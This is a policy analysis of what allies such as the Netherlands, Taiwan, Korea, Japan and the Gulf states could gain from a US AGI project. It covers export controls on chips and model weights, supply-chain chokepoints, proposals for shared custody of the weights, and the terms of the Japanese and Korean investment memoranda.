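Every copy also gives thieves another target. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since, but an ally asking for a copy should expect to have to prove that its own security is at least as good as the project's.

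US law on exporting model weights became looser on paper in November 2026, when the Trump administration formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule in January 2025, and it would have controlled exports of some weights. The repeal gives allies little assurance, since the government had restricted Fable and Mythos five months before the repeal with a letter to one company.

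### Chips and data centres on allied soil

The AI Diffusion Rule also shows how hard it is for an ally to rely on American promises about chips. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Countries and companies that accepted security conditions were to get the best American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

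Two months later, President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order. It promotes packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers. Sellers must still comply with export controls, so the programme gives allies no right to keep buying the packages.

A chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporting advanced chips to about 40 countries already required a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates unless every company in the deal was approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Some friendly countries face other restrictions. For example, Israeli chip designers can't get one of the two approvals that let factories ship their chips without a licence.

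Most of the likely partners in an AGI project can still buy chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the US rule doesn't ban American chips from data centres in allied countries, but does restrict what the data centres may do with them. A data centre needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, and it must tell its suppliers who its customers are.

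Suppose a Japanese company has two linked data centres and rents the equivalent of 500 H100s in each to a Chinese company. The total is 16 million TPP, which is over the limit. The Japanese company must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions" (rule quoted in Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), even though it bought the chips lawfully before the rule existed.

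Companies might challenge this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside its export rules. The department had also supported a bill that would have given it the power to regulate such rentals, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

An ally in a dispute with the United States would still have the chips in its own data centre. The United States could refuse to sell it replacements or newer chips, so the data centre would gradually become less useful. But the ally would have months or years to find another supplier or settle the dispute, whereas it could lose access to a model in an American data centre within hours.

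Hosting a data centre would not give an ally the right to use it. Head Topics reports that Anthropic is considering Australia, among other countries, for a second group of data centres to train its models. If Anthropic built them there, Australia would gain jobs and some leverage, since it could cut off the electricity. It would gain computing power only if it negotiated a share.

### Income, findings and staff

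A share of income is the easiest to measure, and American courts protect it better than they protect access, because it is property. But the set-aside would reduce it too, because the project earns nothing from computing power it uses for training or for the US armed forces.

Findings may be a valuable part of an ally's share. According to unwire.hk, some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many the participants fixed. But an ally that uses the affected software would benefit from learning about the flaws, even without access to Mythos. Anthropic has agreed to take part in a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and allies could ask to join it.

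An ally can't tell what the United States has left out of the information it shares. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, and also whenever the project scales up its computing by a set amount or a model shows a dangerous capability from an agreed list. The reports would go to the board, designated US officials and the project's own auditors and risk monitors. An ally that received the same reports would at least notice when a regular one didn't arrive.

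Staff places are easy to count, but the June order suddenly made some of them almost useless by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from working with its two newest models. Two weeks later, those employees were allowed to use Mythos 5 again. An ally's engineers would take their experience home even if the United States expelled them from the project.

### What shared custody could secure

Under Forethought's plan for shared custody, each of the nine founding members would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. Cryptographers have long known how to split a key into nine pieces so that any six reconstruct it and five reveal nothing.

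The United States then could not unlock the weights alone, but six allies could unlock them without it. Washington would probably demand a piece that is always needed to unlock them, which would give it a veto of its own. Four allies would have to refuse together to block an unlocking.

Splitting the key protects the weights in storage. But the chips need the unlocked weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines might then copy them. Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area meant to hide data even from the computer's owner. Nobody has publicly shown that this protection would hold against a government that has the machines and assigns its best engineers to break in. Forethought makes its plan conditional on the method being "technically feasible".

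The shutdown switches in Forethought's plan have a similar weakness. An ally could use one to stop the United States from taking over the project, unless American engineers had already disconnected it. And if each founder's leaders could shut everything down, one careless or compromised government could interrupt the work of all the others.

Chipmakers might eventually build the controls into the chips. The chips could then stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their permission. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a US project explore similar controls, mainly to check compliance with international agreements. These controls could make it much harder for the United States to seize the project, but they would also let the United States disable chips on allied soil. An ally that already had its own data centre and a copy of the weights might be safer with ordinary chips.

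## Which allied inputs could the United States not easily replace?

An ally that wants a firm right to American AI has to offer something in return. Its position is strongest if it supplies a **chokepoint input**, a good or service needed for frontier AI that very few suppliers can provide and that is slow to replace. Canada's robotic arm was the equivalent for the Space Station, which is probably why the treaty lets the United States keep using the arm if Canada leaves.

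American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but they rely on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. The suppliers also rely on the United States and on each other. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that nobody in this supply chain is fully autonomous. An ally's bargaining power therefore depends on how badly the United States needs its product and how much the ally would lose by withholding it.

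### The machines only ASML makes

ASML, a private Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the silicon wafers that factories cut into chips. The Dutch government can block exports of the machines by refusing a licence, but it has much less say over how many ASML makes or which customer gets one first.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in March 2026 that making the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2 million wafer passes through EUV machines. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to roughly 590,000 passes a year, so three and a half machines can supply about a gigawatt of chips a year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, and the finished data centre costs about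 $50 billion.

Patel thought chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of these machines. ASML aimed to ship 60 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, according to Live in the Future, which relays a Reuters analysis. The 2026 shipments would bring the total in use to about 335 by the end of that year.

Suppose the Dutch government stopped exports of new EUV machines on 1 January 2027 but let ASML keep servicing the old ones. Chip factories would keep producing at the same rate. Customers need many months to reassemble and test a new machine, so assume it starts work six months after shipping and its first chips reach a data centre six months after that. AI developers would not notice the ban until early 2028. By the end of that year, their new chips would come from 335 machines instead of 415, so they would get about a fifth fewer than expected. If ASML would otherwise have shipped another 90 machines in 2028,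 the shortfall would reach a third by the end of 2029.

A ban on service would affect machines already in use. ASML has around 10,000 support staff, and a stopped machine costs thousands of euros a minute, according to the company's *Customer support*. Chinese factories would begin to produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Those factories use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. EUV machines, which fire lasers at droplets of tin to produce their light, are more complicated and might fail sooner, perhaps within six months.

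If chips again take six months to reach a data centre, a ban on servicing machines would begin to slow training after one to two years. A ban on new machines would slow training at least as soon, but a service ban could do much more damage. If the machines worked only 60% of the time instead of 90%, output would fall by a third, and it would probably keep falling.

A service ban would also be harder to enforce. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the lasers, has trained ASML's staff to do over 95% of the service work on them and keeps spare parts on site. Factories in Taiwan or the United States could try to hire those engineers and strip some machines for parts to repair others.

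Neither ban would stop training altogether, because developers could keep using their existing chips and move some from serving customers to training new models.

The Netherlands would also have trouble targeting the United States with an export ban. In the third quarter of 2026, 13% of ASML's equipment sales went to the United States, 32% to Taiwan and 31% to South Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. A ban on sales to American factories alone would barely affect AI training, because most AI chips come from Taiwan. A ban on sales to all three would cost ASML about three-quarters of its equipment sales and turn Taiwan and South Korea, two of the Netherlands' most useful potential allies, against the Dutch.

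The United States could retaliate too. ASML's light sources come from San Diego and another major part comes from Connecticut, so Washington could stop ASML from finishing new EUV machines for anyone. Germany could do the same, because the German company Zeiss makes the most important optics. Each machine contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and Patel describes their production as "quite artisanal". But Zeiss earns money from these mirrors only if ASML can sell the machines.

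### Chips, memory and chemicals from East Asia

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processor chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2025, perhaps only two or three factories could make most of the chips used for AI. A new factory takes two to three years to build, and other companies' factories could not quickly take over the work. If TSMC stopped shipments, American developers would probably run out of new chips within months, much sooner than after a Dutch ban.

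Taiwan would find it very hard to withhold chips from the United States. It relies on American support against China, and many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips helps protect them. A cutoff would endanger both kinds of protection. TSMC also needs American customers, design software and equipment.

TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. Patel considers packaging much simpler than making the chips and thinks the industry can expand it faster, so it is a weaker chokepoint.

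**High-bandwidth memory** consists of stacks of chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Its suppliers are two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, which could not soon replace both Korean companies. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 170,000 memory wafers, nearly three times the number of processor wafers. The newsletter writer upcurious adds in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory.

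A Korean embargo could stop production of new AI chips as soon as stocks of memory ran out, probably within months. But SK Hynix would lose its largest customer, Nvidia. South Korea also depends on American troops for its defence.

Japan's strongest position is in chemicals. Its companies make most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a lithography machine print a pattern on a wafer. Photoresist deteriorates, so factories can't store several years' supply. Another Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, makes the machines that apply it.

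Japan has already tried something similar against another ally. In July 2019, during a political dispute, it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running and found some alternative suppliers, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The case shows how quickly customers can start looking for other suppliers when their supply is threatened. It doesn't show that a factory could do without Japanese photoresist, because the restrictions were milder than an embargo.

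### Electricity, sites and people

Canada, France and the Nordic countries have cheap electricity that could run data centres, as Belfield notes. Their governments own some of the main power companies, so they control this input more directly than the Dutch government controls ASML. But the United States can generate more electricity at home. Patel thinks the power shortage is solvable because developers can buy generating equipment from many manufacturers, according to 2ooks' *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026). Data centres are also quick to build; Amazon has finished some in eight months.

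An ally that offers electricity mainly saves the United States time. Its ability to cut off the electricity matters more after the data centre opens, because moving a large cluster of chips would interrupt the work. But an ally that cut off the supply would lose income and perhaps any further American chips.

The largest Gulf project is a campus in Abu Dhabi that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. It is planned to have five gigawatts of data centres, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At Patel's price, the whole campus would cost about $250 billion. The Emirates supply the site and power, and American companies are to run much of the computing. The Emirati government closely controls what it contributes, but the campus needs American chips and, under the rule of November 2026, usually an American licence for them.

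The Gulf also carries more physical risk than Canada or Norway. During the war with Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several weeks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). An American project that depended on Abu Dhabi would want spare capacity elsewhere, which would weaken the Emirates' bargaining position.

Foreign-born researchers are essential to American AI companies, but their home governments can't withhold them, because a British or Canadian engineer in California decides for herself whether to stay. Many of her colleagues come from China and India, which would probably not be founding partners. Allied governments could pay researchers to come home. Experienced researchers might take years to replace, but it might also take years for large numbers of them to leave. Washington could drive them away faster with more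 orders like the one it gave Anthropic in June.

For each input, the table gives a rough estimate of what would happen if new supply stopped.

| Input | Who controls it | When the US would feel the loss | What the supplier needs from the US | Who would probably lose more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch machines and German optics | Private firms, with state export licences | After one to two years | Light sources and other parts | The Netherlands |
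| Taiwanese chips | Private firm, with state export controls | Within months | Defence, software and customers | Taiwan |
| Korean memory | Private firms, with state export controls | Within months | Defence, equipment and customers | South Korea |
| Japanese chemicals | Private firms, with state export controls | Within months | Defence and customers | Japan |
| Electricity and sites | Often the state | At once for data centres there, otherwise later | Chips and tenants | The host |
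| Researchers | The researchers | Gradually, over years | Jobs and computing power | Unclear |

Losing any of the first four inputs would hurt the United States badly, but withholding one would usually hurt the supplier more. An ally might still threaten to withhold one if it feared that being excluded from the project would hurt it even more.

### Bringing production home

The United States has offered large subsidies to chipmakers that build there, and TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona. Belfield doubted in 2024 that this would be enough, since TSMC planned to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 support his view so far, since Taiwan and South Korea together bought almost five times as much equipment as the United States did. One quarter can be unusual, but equipment orders indicate where chips will be made in two years.

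Chip factories in the United States would reduce its dependence on Taiwan but not on the Dutch company ASML or on Japanese chemicals. They might also strengthen the Dutch bargaining position. If the United States made half of its own AI chips, the Netherlands could slow American production without also harming Taiwan and South Korea.

Allied suppliers still have reason to negotiate early. Chipmaking restrictions hurt at first but encourage the buyer to stockpile, find substitutes and pay for research at home, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains. For example, Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The United States starts with more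 money and better technology, so it could probably replace allied suppliers faster than China has replaced foreign ones.

### What allies have received for cooperating

The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, and it extended its controls to the best DUV machines in 2023. Japan also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. Both countries had their own security reasons but were also responding to American pressure. Neither obtained a guaranteed share of American chips or AI models in return.

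The Dutch instead face a US demand for broader restrictions. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend the restrictions to many other DUV machines. The Senate version would give the US government 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, with a possible 90-day extension (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If talks fail, the United States would apply its own restrictions to foreign companies under certain conditions.

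ASML's chief financial officer warned that a complete ban on servicing machines in China could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15%. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, responded that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission has asked Congress to drop the bill.

In early December, the last committee chairman who had to approve the move agreed to add the bill to the annual defence legislation, which almost always passes. Congress had softened the bill slightly, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than be banned from servicing them, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Dutch objections may have helped, but American toolmakers also sell to China and had an interest in the same change.

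**Pax Silica**, launched in December 2025, is the main American attempt to organise allied suppliers. The partnership aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. By August 2026, 25 parties had signed its declaration, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. Members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands and the European Union joined in June. Taiwan took part in the first meetings but had not signed by March, according to a Wikipedia article copied to Kris Yotam's wiki.

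Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that Sjoerdsma signed Pax Silica while in Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act. He expected membership to strengthen the Netherlands' trading position. Membership gave the Dutch another place to talk to the Americans but did not settle the dispute over ASML export controls, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

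On 15 November the United States and nine other members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which commits the signatories to protecting sensitive technology and setting up working groups, including one on supply chains. It mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but gives no member a right to chips, computing power or a vote. The Netherlands and the EU did not sign, though they may later. The text also calls for cooperation in enforcing technology controls, which would have been awkward for them during the dispute over ASML.

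The Emirates are getting more from their membership. When they joined in January, their minister said they would get faster American approval for investments and "structured" access to technology, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026). They are also getting the campus. The United States could replace Emirati electricity much more easily than Dutch machines, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the difference.

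Timing may explain some of it. The Emirates were offering sites and money that the United States did not yet have, whereas the Netherlands had already imposed most of the controls Washington wanted. In 2002, ESA likewise got better terms from NASA for hardware it had yet to deliver than for money it had already spent. The Emirates' request was also easier to grant, because building a campus abroad brings business to American chip companies, while letting ASML sell more machines to China would conflict directly with American policy.

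### Could the suppliers bargain together?

Belfield thinks allied governments excluded from a US AGI project might have a credible alternative. They could combine the Dutch and East Asian chip supply with British and Canadian researchers and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. Even if their own project never caught up, withholding these inputs would slow the American one and let China close the gap, which would give Washington a good reason to include them.

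The inputs can't substitute for one another, which supports this argument. Buying more Japanese photoresist, for example, wouldn't make up for missing lithography machines. The United States needs every essential input, so it can't defeat an embargo by making a generous offer to one country. NASA was in a stronger position after it suspended Gateway, because Italy's habitat was useful on the Moon without hardware from the rest of Europe.

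But a supplier that reached its own deal with Washington could still undermine the others. If the Netherlands stopped shipping machines, TSMC and the Korean memory companies would lose future production. Their governments might then join the Americans in pressing the Dutch to resume. A coalition would have to compensate its members for such losses, and nobody has offered to do so.

Military dependence is an even greater problem. Belfield himself doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan could replace American protection, or that Britain and France could protect them instead. The United States can also combine a threat to withdraw protection with threats over chips or trade. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, cites economic research on how a dominant state coordinates such threats. Allied suppliers have fewer threats to combine, and each government would worry about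 a different American response.

Recent events suggest that the allies would not stay united for long. Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco declaration without the Netherlands, ten days before the Dutch foreign minister publicly said his government was trying to stop the MATCH Act. Japan had reasons to support the Dutch, because the bill would also restrict Tokyo Electron, which gets an even larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. The declaration was general enough to leave Japan free to oppose the bill, but it did nothing to build a common position with the Dutch.

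*GPS-Bench* (2026) provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. In this simulation, AI agents played the governments and companies in a dispute over American chip controls on China. The European, Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese players formed joint projects with the American side, and none of the 77 coalitions included players from both the American and Chinese sides. However, the players representing the toolmakers, TSMC and the EU agreed that the controls should be more limited. The agents may have repeated patterns from their training data, and the simulation did not test a dispute between the United States and its allies over access to AGI.

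A coalition would be more likely to last if it asked for something modest instead of a full embargo. For example, allied governments might agree to favour factories in countries that guaranteed them access to the newest models, and process licences for other buyers more slowly. Chipmakers expect demand for their products to exceed supply until at least 2028, and ASML can't make enough machines for all its customers in 2027 or 2028, so it could sell a machine meant for an American factory to another customer at little cost to itself.

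They would need ASML's cooperation because they don't control its order book. The effect would be small while so few of the machines go to the United States, but it would grow as more factories opened there. Washington would find it harder to present a longer wait as a hostile act, though it could respond by taking longer to approve chips for allied data centres.

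## Do allied investment pledges buy any control?

In 2025, Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea pledged $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs. AI is among the target industries for both pledges. Japan's pledge alone is 50 times what Japan, Europe and Canada together had planned to invest in the Space Station, without adjusting for inflation.

So far, Japan and Korea's investment pledges have bought them no computing power or access to AI models. They get part of the income, some orders for their companies and a tariff promise that the United States can withdraw. Their main decision right is to refuse a project, but doing so carries a penalty.

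### Who chooses the projects

Japan and the United States signed their memorandum on strategic investments on 4 September 2025. Under it, the US president selects each project on the recommendation of an American committee under the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. That committee first consults a second committee with members from both countries, where Japan can raise strategic and legal concerns but has no vote on the recommendation. The United States then creates and manages a company for each investment.

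Japan's memorandum became a model for other countries, as IELP Blog's *Have the Japanese turned investment lemons into investment project lemonade?* (2025) predicted. Korea signed a similar one in November 2025, with some extra protection. Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) sets out the Korean terms. The institute is a registered agent of a Korean public body, though its analysis is critical of the deal.

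| Term | Japan | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $550 billion | $200 billion in cash, $150 billion for shipbuilding |
| Deadline | Pay by 19 January 2029 | Announce projects by January 2029, pay later |
| Yearly cap | None | $20 billion on the cash part |
| Who selects | US president | US president |
| Commercial test | None in the memorandum | Income must be enough to repay the investment with interest |
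| Penalty for refusing | Less income, possible tariffs | Less income, possible tariffs |
| Split of cash | 50/50, then 90% to the US | 50/50, then 90% to the US |

The split does not apply to Korea's shipbuilding money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025).

Neither memorandum is legally binding. Japan's provides only for consultation if the two governments disagree. Either government can end it at any time by written notice, and the two would then discuss what to do with the existing investments. As manager, the United States owes Japan no fiduciary duty, so it need not put Japan's financial interests first. A Station partner, by contrast, owns its module and gets a year's notice if the United States leaves.

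Even the clear parts of the text have given little protection. Both memoranda set the payment date at "no less than" 45 business days after the ally learns of the president's choice. But *No '45-Day Safety Net' for U.S. Investments* (Kim, 2026) reported that the Korean and American negotiators had understood this to mean *within* 45 business days. Korean officials decided to pay within that time because Washington was pressing them, and one said it was unrealistic to rely on the wording.

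### What happens if an ally refuses

Japan may decline to fund any project "in its sole discretion", after consulting the United States. It would then lose the interest portion of its income, apparently on its other investments too, until the United States had collected an extra amount equal to the money Japan withheld. The president could also raise tariffs on Japanese goods to any rate he chose. The Japan Times calls this a "boomerang" clause.

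The power to refuse still has some value. The United States proposed Japan's first three projects and wanted to announce them by the end of January 2026, but the talks stalled over costs and profitability. The Japan News' *Japan, U.S. Name 3 Inaugural Investment Projects* (2026) reports that Japan agreed in February, after the Americans made concessions on interest rates and business costs.

Korea strengthened its position by writing conditions into its own law. Jun's (2026) *대미투자 압력에 대비한 안전판 `대미투자특별법`, 의미와 시사점* describes a special act that requires two Korean committees to approve each project. If a project is not commercially sound, the government also needs the consent of a parliamentary committee. According to The Asia Business Daily's *USD 200 Billion Pipeline for U.S. Investment Opens*, a June 2026 decree set the test for commercial soundness, requiring Korea's expected income to cover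 its investment plus interest based on the yield on 20-year US government bonds.

The commercial test lets a Korean minister tell Washington that he has no legal power to fund a bad project. Jun, who works for the research institute of the steelmaker POSCO, expects the test to be Korea's first defence against political pressure. But he points out that US law will determine how much financial and management information Korea can see, even though Korea provides all the money.

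Building these institutions took time. Osterberg noted in *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU* that in August 2026 Korea still had no project, while Japan had several. In January, Trump threatened to raise Korean tariffs back to 25% because Korea's parliament had not yet passed the law.

### What Japan would earn from a $10 billion project

Suppose Japan invests $10 billion at 5% interest in a factory that should last at least 20 years. The two governments set the interest rate by adding a margin for risk to an American benchmark.

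Each year Japan is due a twentieth of its investment, or $500 million, plus interest on the rest. In the first year the interest is also $500 million, so Japan is due $1 billion. The United States receives a dollar for every dollar Japan receives, although it has invested no cash. Once each has received $1 billion, the United States gets 90% of anything left.

| Cash the factory produces in its first year | Japan gets | The US gets |
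|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | $600 million | $600 million |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $2.4 billion | $1.04 billion | $1.36 billion |

Japan's figures are before American taxes, which come out of its share. The memorandum's appendix calculates the amounts period by period, so the switch to 90% seems to happen within each year, as in the table. Press reports usually describe a single switch once Japan has recovered its money.

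For Japan to be paid in full, the factory must produce cash worth 20% of its cost in the first year. Over 20 years it must produce $30.5 billion, half of which goes to the United States.

A factory that produced $1.2 billion a year would give a sole owner an annual return of about 10%. Japan would get back $12 billion over 20 years, an annual return of about 1.8%. If Japan had borrowed the money at 5%, it would lose heavily.

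Refusing to fund another project would reduce Japan's income further, from $1.04 billion to $640 million in the first year in the table's best case. If Japan had refused to fund a $2 billion project, the United States would need about six years to collect that sum from this factory alone.

Korea's split uses the same formula, but it is unclear whether profits from one project can offset losses on another. The original plan was to pool them. Kim reports that, at American insistence, the formal contract calculates profits and losses project by project. Three weeks later, the Korean government still described an equal split until it recovers its principal "across all projects", according to CNA's *South Korea unveils major energy investment plans in US*. Without pooling, Korea could lose $10 billion on one failed plant and still hand over 90% of the extra cash from a successful one.

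### Where the money is going

The table lists the main projects announced by October 2026, except Japan's second batch. The values of the first three come from LB.ua's *США та Японія презентували перші мегапроєкти в рамках угоди на 550 млрд* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting.

| Project | Investor | Value | Link to AI | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas power plant, Ohio | Japan | $33 billion | Electricity for data centres | Announced in February |
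| Oil export terminal, Texas | Japan | $2.1 billion | None | Announced in February |
| Synthetic diamond factory, Georgia | Japan | $600 million | Material for processing chips | Announced in February |
| Two chip factories, New York | Japan | Up to $21 billion | Chips, but not leading AI processors | Announced in October |
| Gas power plant, Texas | Korea | $22.3 billion | Electricity for data centres | First $2.4 billion paid |
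| Eight nuclear reactors | Korea | Up to $120 billion | Electricity, partly for AI | Each needs approval |
| Gas pipeline and terminal, Alaska | Korea | $54 billion | None directly | Under review |

Japan's second batch of U.S. investments brought its total to more than $100 billion. In March, officials were considering reactors, display screens and copper for the second batch, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s 2nd Round of U.S. Investments May Be Worth Over $100 Billion* (2026).

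Most of the money in the table would go into electricity, and AI developers would be among the main customers. But governments have paid much less than the announced sums. Trump presented all three Korean projects as firm, and together they would take almost all of the $200 billion. Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, confirmed only the Texas plant and said his government would not join the Alaska project if it was not viable, according to Viet Nam News' *South Korea kicks off US investment plan*.

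Japan's government expects only 1 to 2% of its $550 billion pledge to be capital and the rest to be loans and guarantees, according to TRT World's *US, Japan announce first tranche of $550B in investments*. In October, it still had to arrange the loans for the chip factories. Japanese banks were reluctant because raising so many dollars is expensive, according to UA.News' *Japan plans up to $21 billion for two New York chip plants*.

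Two of the projects come with something like a right of use. The oil terminal's planners envisage sending crude to Japan in an emergency. GlobalFoundries, the operator of the chip factories, would like to give American and Japanese customers priority, its chief executive said in The Korea Times' *Japan to invest up to $21 billion in two US chip factories* (2026). Neither arrangement gives Japan a fixed share, like its 12.8% of the Station's crew time, and neither involves AI.

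Japan may get a chance to ask for more. *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's trade minister expects AI and chips to feature heavily in the next round. The memorandum already provides for the United States to seek buyers for what a project produces. If Japan paid for a data centre, it would get only dollars under the standard terms, but it could ask to be one of those buyers, with a guaranteed share of the computing power.

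### The pledges after the Supreme Court ruling

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency economic powers to impose tariffs. The ruling removed the legal basis for the general tariffs that Japan and Korea had pledged investment to reduce. It did not affect tariffs on cars and steel, which the government had imposed under a different law.

Neither country withdrew its pledge. The US quickly introduced a temporary tariff on all countries and opened investigations that could justify new tariffs. Jun concluded that Korea could not realistically ignore its agreement, and the Korean parliament passed the special act three weeks after the ruling.

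US trade pressure on Korea continued after Korea began investing. By early October the United States had imposed a new 12.5% tariff on many Korean goods over imports made with forced labour, according to The Korea Times' *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (2026). The United States was also investigating excess industrial capacity in 16 economies, and Korean officials feared that a second tariff would take the total above the agreed 15%. Trump had also threatened to double tariffs unless Korea joined the Alaska project.

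Korea made its first payment partly to secure the 15% tariff ceiling, and within days the United States was asking for another investment. This is a fairly pure case of hold-up. Japan has little more security, since the United States states in their memorandum only that it "does not intend" to raise the agreed tariffs while Japan keeps paying.

### Pledges that leave companies in charge

Other allies made looser promises but may keep more control. In the joint statement of August 2025, the European Union said its companies were "expected" to invest $600 billion in the United States by 2028 and that it "intends" to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The EU can't order private companies to invest, and the statement gives the US president no power to choose their projects.

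Taiwan agreed in January 2026 that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and that its government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. A Taiwanese company that builds a factory in Arizona owns and runs it, so it decides what to make there and keeps the profits. The Taiwanese government gets no such control, and it loses some bargaining power as production moves to the United States.

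The Gulf pledges are larger and vaguer. In 2025 the White House announced $1.4 trillion over ten years from the United Arab Emirates and $600 billion from Saudi Arabia, but it did not publish terms comparable to Japan's. The announcements do not entitle either government to a share of American computing power.

### What shares in the companies carry

Gulf states and Singapore have also bought shares directly. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and the state funds of Qatar and Singapore joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. The funds will keep any gains in proportion to their shares, whereas Japan has to give 90% of the best returns to the United States.

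State funds that hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic get little say over the AI. Neither company announced a board seat for a state fund when it took the money. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. A state fund with ordinary shares might be able to vote on some company matters, but it could not choose who decides when to release a model. These rights are close to what an ally would get from the lowest class of shares in Bostrom's open investment proposal.

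Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, has a much larger stake, owning most of GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries will earn fees for building and running the two factories in New York and for licensing its technology to them, while Japan supplies all the capital. Abu Dhabi therefore has more influence than Japan over the factories' operator, although Washington could still restrict how a foreign owner uses that influence. The US government is also acquiring another 4% of GlobalFoundries, which will raise its holding to about 7%.

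No ally could easily buy a majority of OpenAI or Anthropic. Both are worth far more than GlobalFoundries, and the US government would probably block such a sale on security grounds.

### The technology deals

The United States signed technology deals with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and Korea the following month. The deals cover areas including joint research, standards and AI safety, but they are non-binding and promise no computing power or access to particular models. Washington paused the British deal that December because it was unhappy with the progress of trade talks. The deal also did not preserve Britain's access to Anthropic's models when the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026.

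These deals can still be useful, because officials who already work together may get information or test a model early without a formal right to do so. But a government can't plan its cyber defences around access that isn't guaranteed.

### Did the allies get a fair price?

Critics see the investment pledges as payment for tariff relief. The Korea Economic Institute argues that Washington has an incentive to choose risky projects, because Korea bears the losses while the United States takes most of the large gains. It also doubts that Korean companies will get the work, since a De Beers subsidiary, not a Japanese company, leads Japan's diamond project. Nori Chiou, an investment manager cited by UA.News, thinks Japan is paying for American chip production and may not gain the technology or factories it wants for itself.

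The governments argue that they gained business as well as lower tariffs. Toshiba and Hitachi expect to supply equipment for the Ohio power plant, and Japanese chip-equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron should get orders from the chip factories. Kim Jung-kwan says the Texas plant should return more than twice Korea's investment. If the reactor plan goes ahead, two of the reactors would be the first of Korean design in the United States. A legal settlement with the American company Westinghouse had restricted Korean access to that market.

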